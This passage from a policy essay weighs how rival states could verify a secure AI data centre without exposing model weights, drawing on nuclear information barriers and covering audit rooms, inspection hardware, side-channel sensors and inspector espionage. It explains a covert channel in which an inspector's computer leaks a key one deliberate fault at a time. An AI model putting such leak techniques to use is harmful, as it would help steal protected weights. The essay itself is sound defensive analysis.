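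A detector that records a full radiation spectrum could still collect more information than the owner wants to disclose. American laboratories therefore developed information barriers, devices that analyse the measurement internally and show inspectors only the conclusion. Cankaya cites two of them, CIVET and TRIS, as models for the audit room. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect fully, and gives a yes-or-no result. TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum in isolation.

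The precedent supports the idea of proving one fact about a secret object, but it is less encouraging for a room full of AI chips. Cankaya notes that after three decades of work, arms control researchers have failed to build electronics that rival states both trust, except for extremely simple chips. An audit room needs more complex chips because it has to run an entire language model, so the 2026 designs rely on separate computers checking one another.

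A data centre's security is also harder to prove than the presence of a warhead. A detector can measure a warhead's radiation, but no instrument can measure whether a building would resist a spy. The Oxford Martin researchers point out that showing something exists is usually much easier than showing that it doesn't. The scientists on the Slava had to find one warhead, while an inspector at an SIDC would have to rule out every route a thief could take, including routes that only a few intelligence services know about.

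### Inspection equipment as a way in

An SIDC's designers try to minimise parts, people and connections, but inspections would add all three. The Oxford Martin researchers describe a general trade-off between transparency and security. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the system that protected his regime. An AI developer would have similar reasons to resist inspection.

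Inspectors' devices could contain hidden spying or sabotage functions. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states use the same simple, open designs. The operator would oversee manufacturing, scan the finished devices, take a random sample apart and physically limit what the devices could send. These measures are convincing for a splitter and fairly convincing for a small hashing device with no software. They are much weaker for the inspector's computers in the audit room, which are too complicated to examine fully and must handle the weights.

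Cankaya accepts that practically no leak from the audit room to the inspector is tolerable. The inspector's computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, because the disagreement would block the verdict. With one such fault a day, it could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in less than nine months. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a maximum number of faults and investigating any excess. It would also help if the inspector's computers never received a key that could unlock the stored weights.

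The Oxford Martin researchers propose putting the audit room in a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. That might reassure the inspector, but the weights would have to leave the SIDC, giving thieves a second copy to target. Cankaya prefers a room inside the operator's building, perhaps as small as three racks, so that confidential data never leaves. This is clearly better for an SIDC, although the inspector would have to trust a room surrounded by its rival's guards.

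The sensors for detecting side channels create the sharpest conflict, because an inspector's antenna beside the servers would be ideally placed to pick up the signals that the SL5 shielding is meant to contain. Cankaya would let such sensors send only an alarm. MIRI also suggests keeping their exact sensitivity secret to discourage cheating, but an operator can hardly approve a foreign sensor without knowing what it can detect. An SIDC would do better to rely on its own heavy shielding. Before the weights arrive, inspectors could test that shielding by measuring from outside how much signal escapes from a transmitter placed inside.

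Inspectors are another risk. Cankaya suggests teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, and Baker and colleagues note that the host's representatives accompany nuclear inspectors at all times. Escorts can stop an inspector from attaching a device, but not from remembering the layout. A multinational team also gives a third country more people to recruit as spies, and the operator can't vet them as it vets its own staff. MIRI proposes taking hardware away for destructive tests, which would be unacceptable if the hardware could still hold weights, so the operator would have to remove and destroy any storage first.

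*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that keeps custody of a model's weights, and suggests that states could also use it to support promises about who has access to the model and how they deploy it. Using one device for both purposes would suit an SIDC, which is meant to have few parts. But a rival would accept the device's evidence only if it trusted the device, and neither state can trust the other to make the chip.

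Doing the most intrusive inspections before the weights arrive could reduce the conflict considerably. Foreign inspectors could examine the walls, take sample devices apart and install the splitters while there is no model in the building to steal. After that, they could receive hashes and use the audit room without entering the areas that hold the weights. A rival would get useful evidence about the building's construction and network traffic, but would learn much less about whether a third country had since recruited one of the staff.
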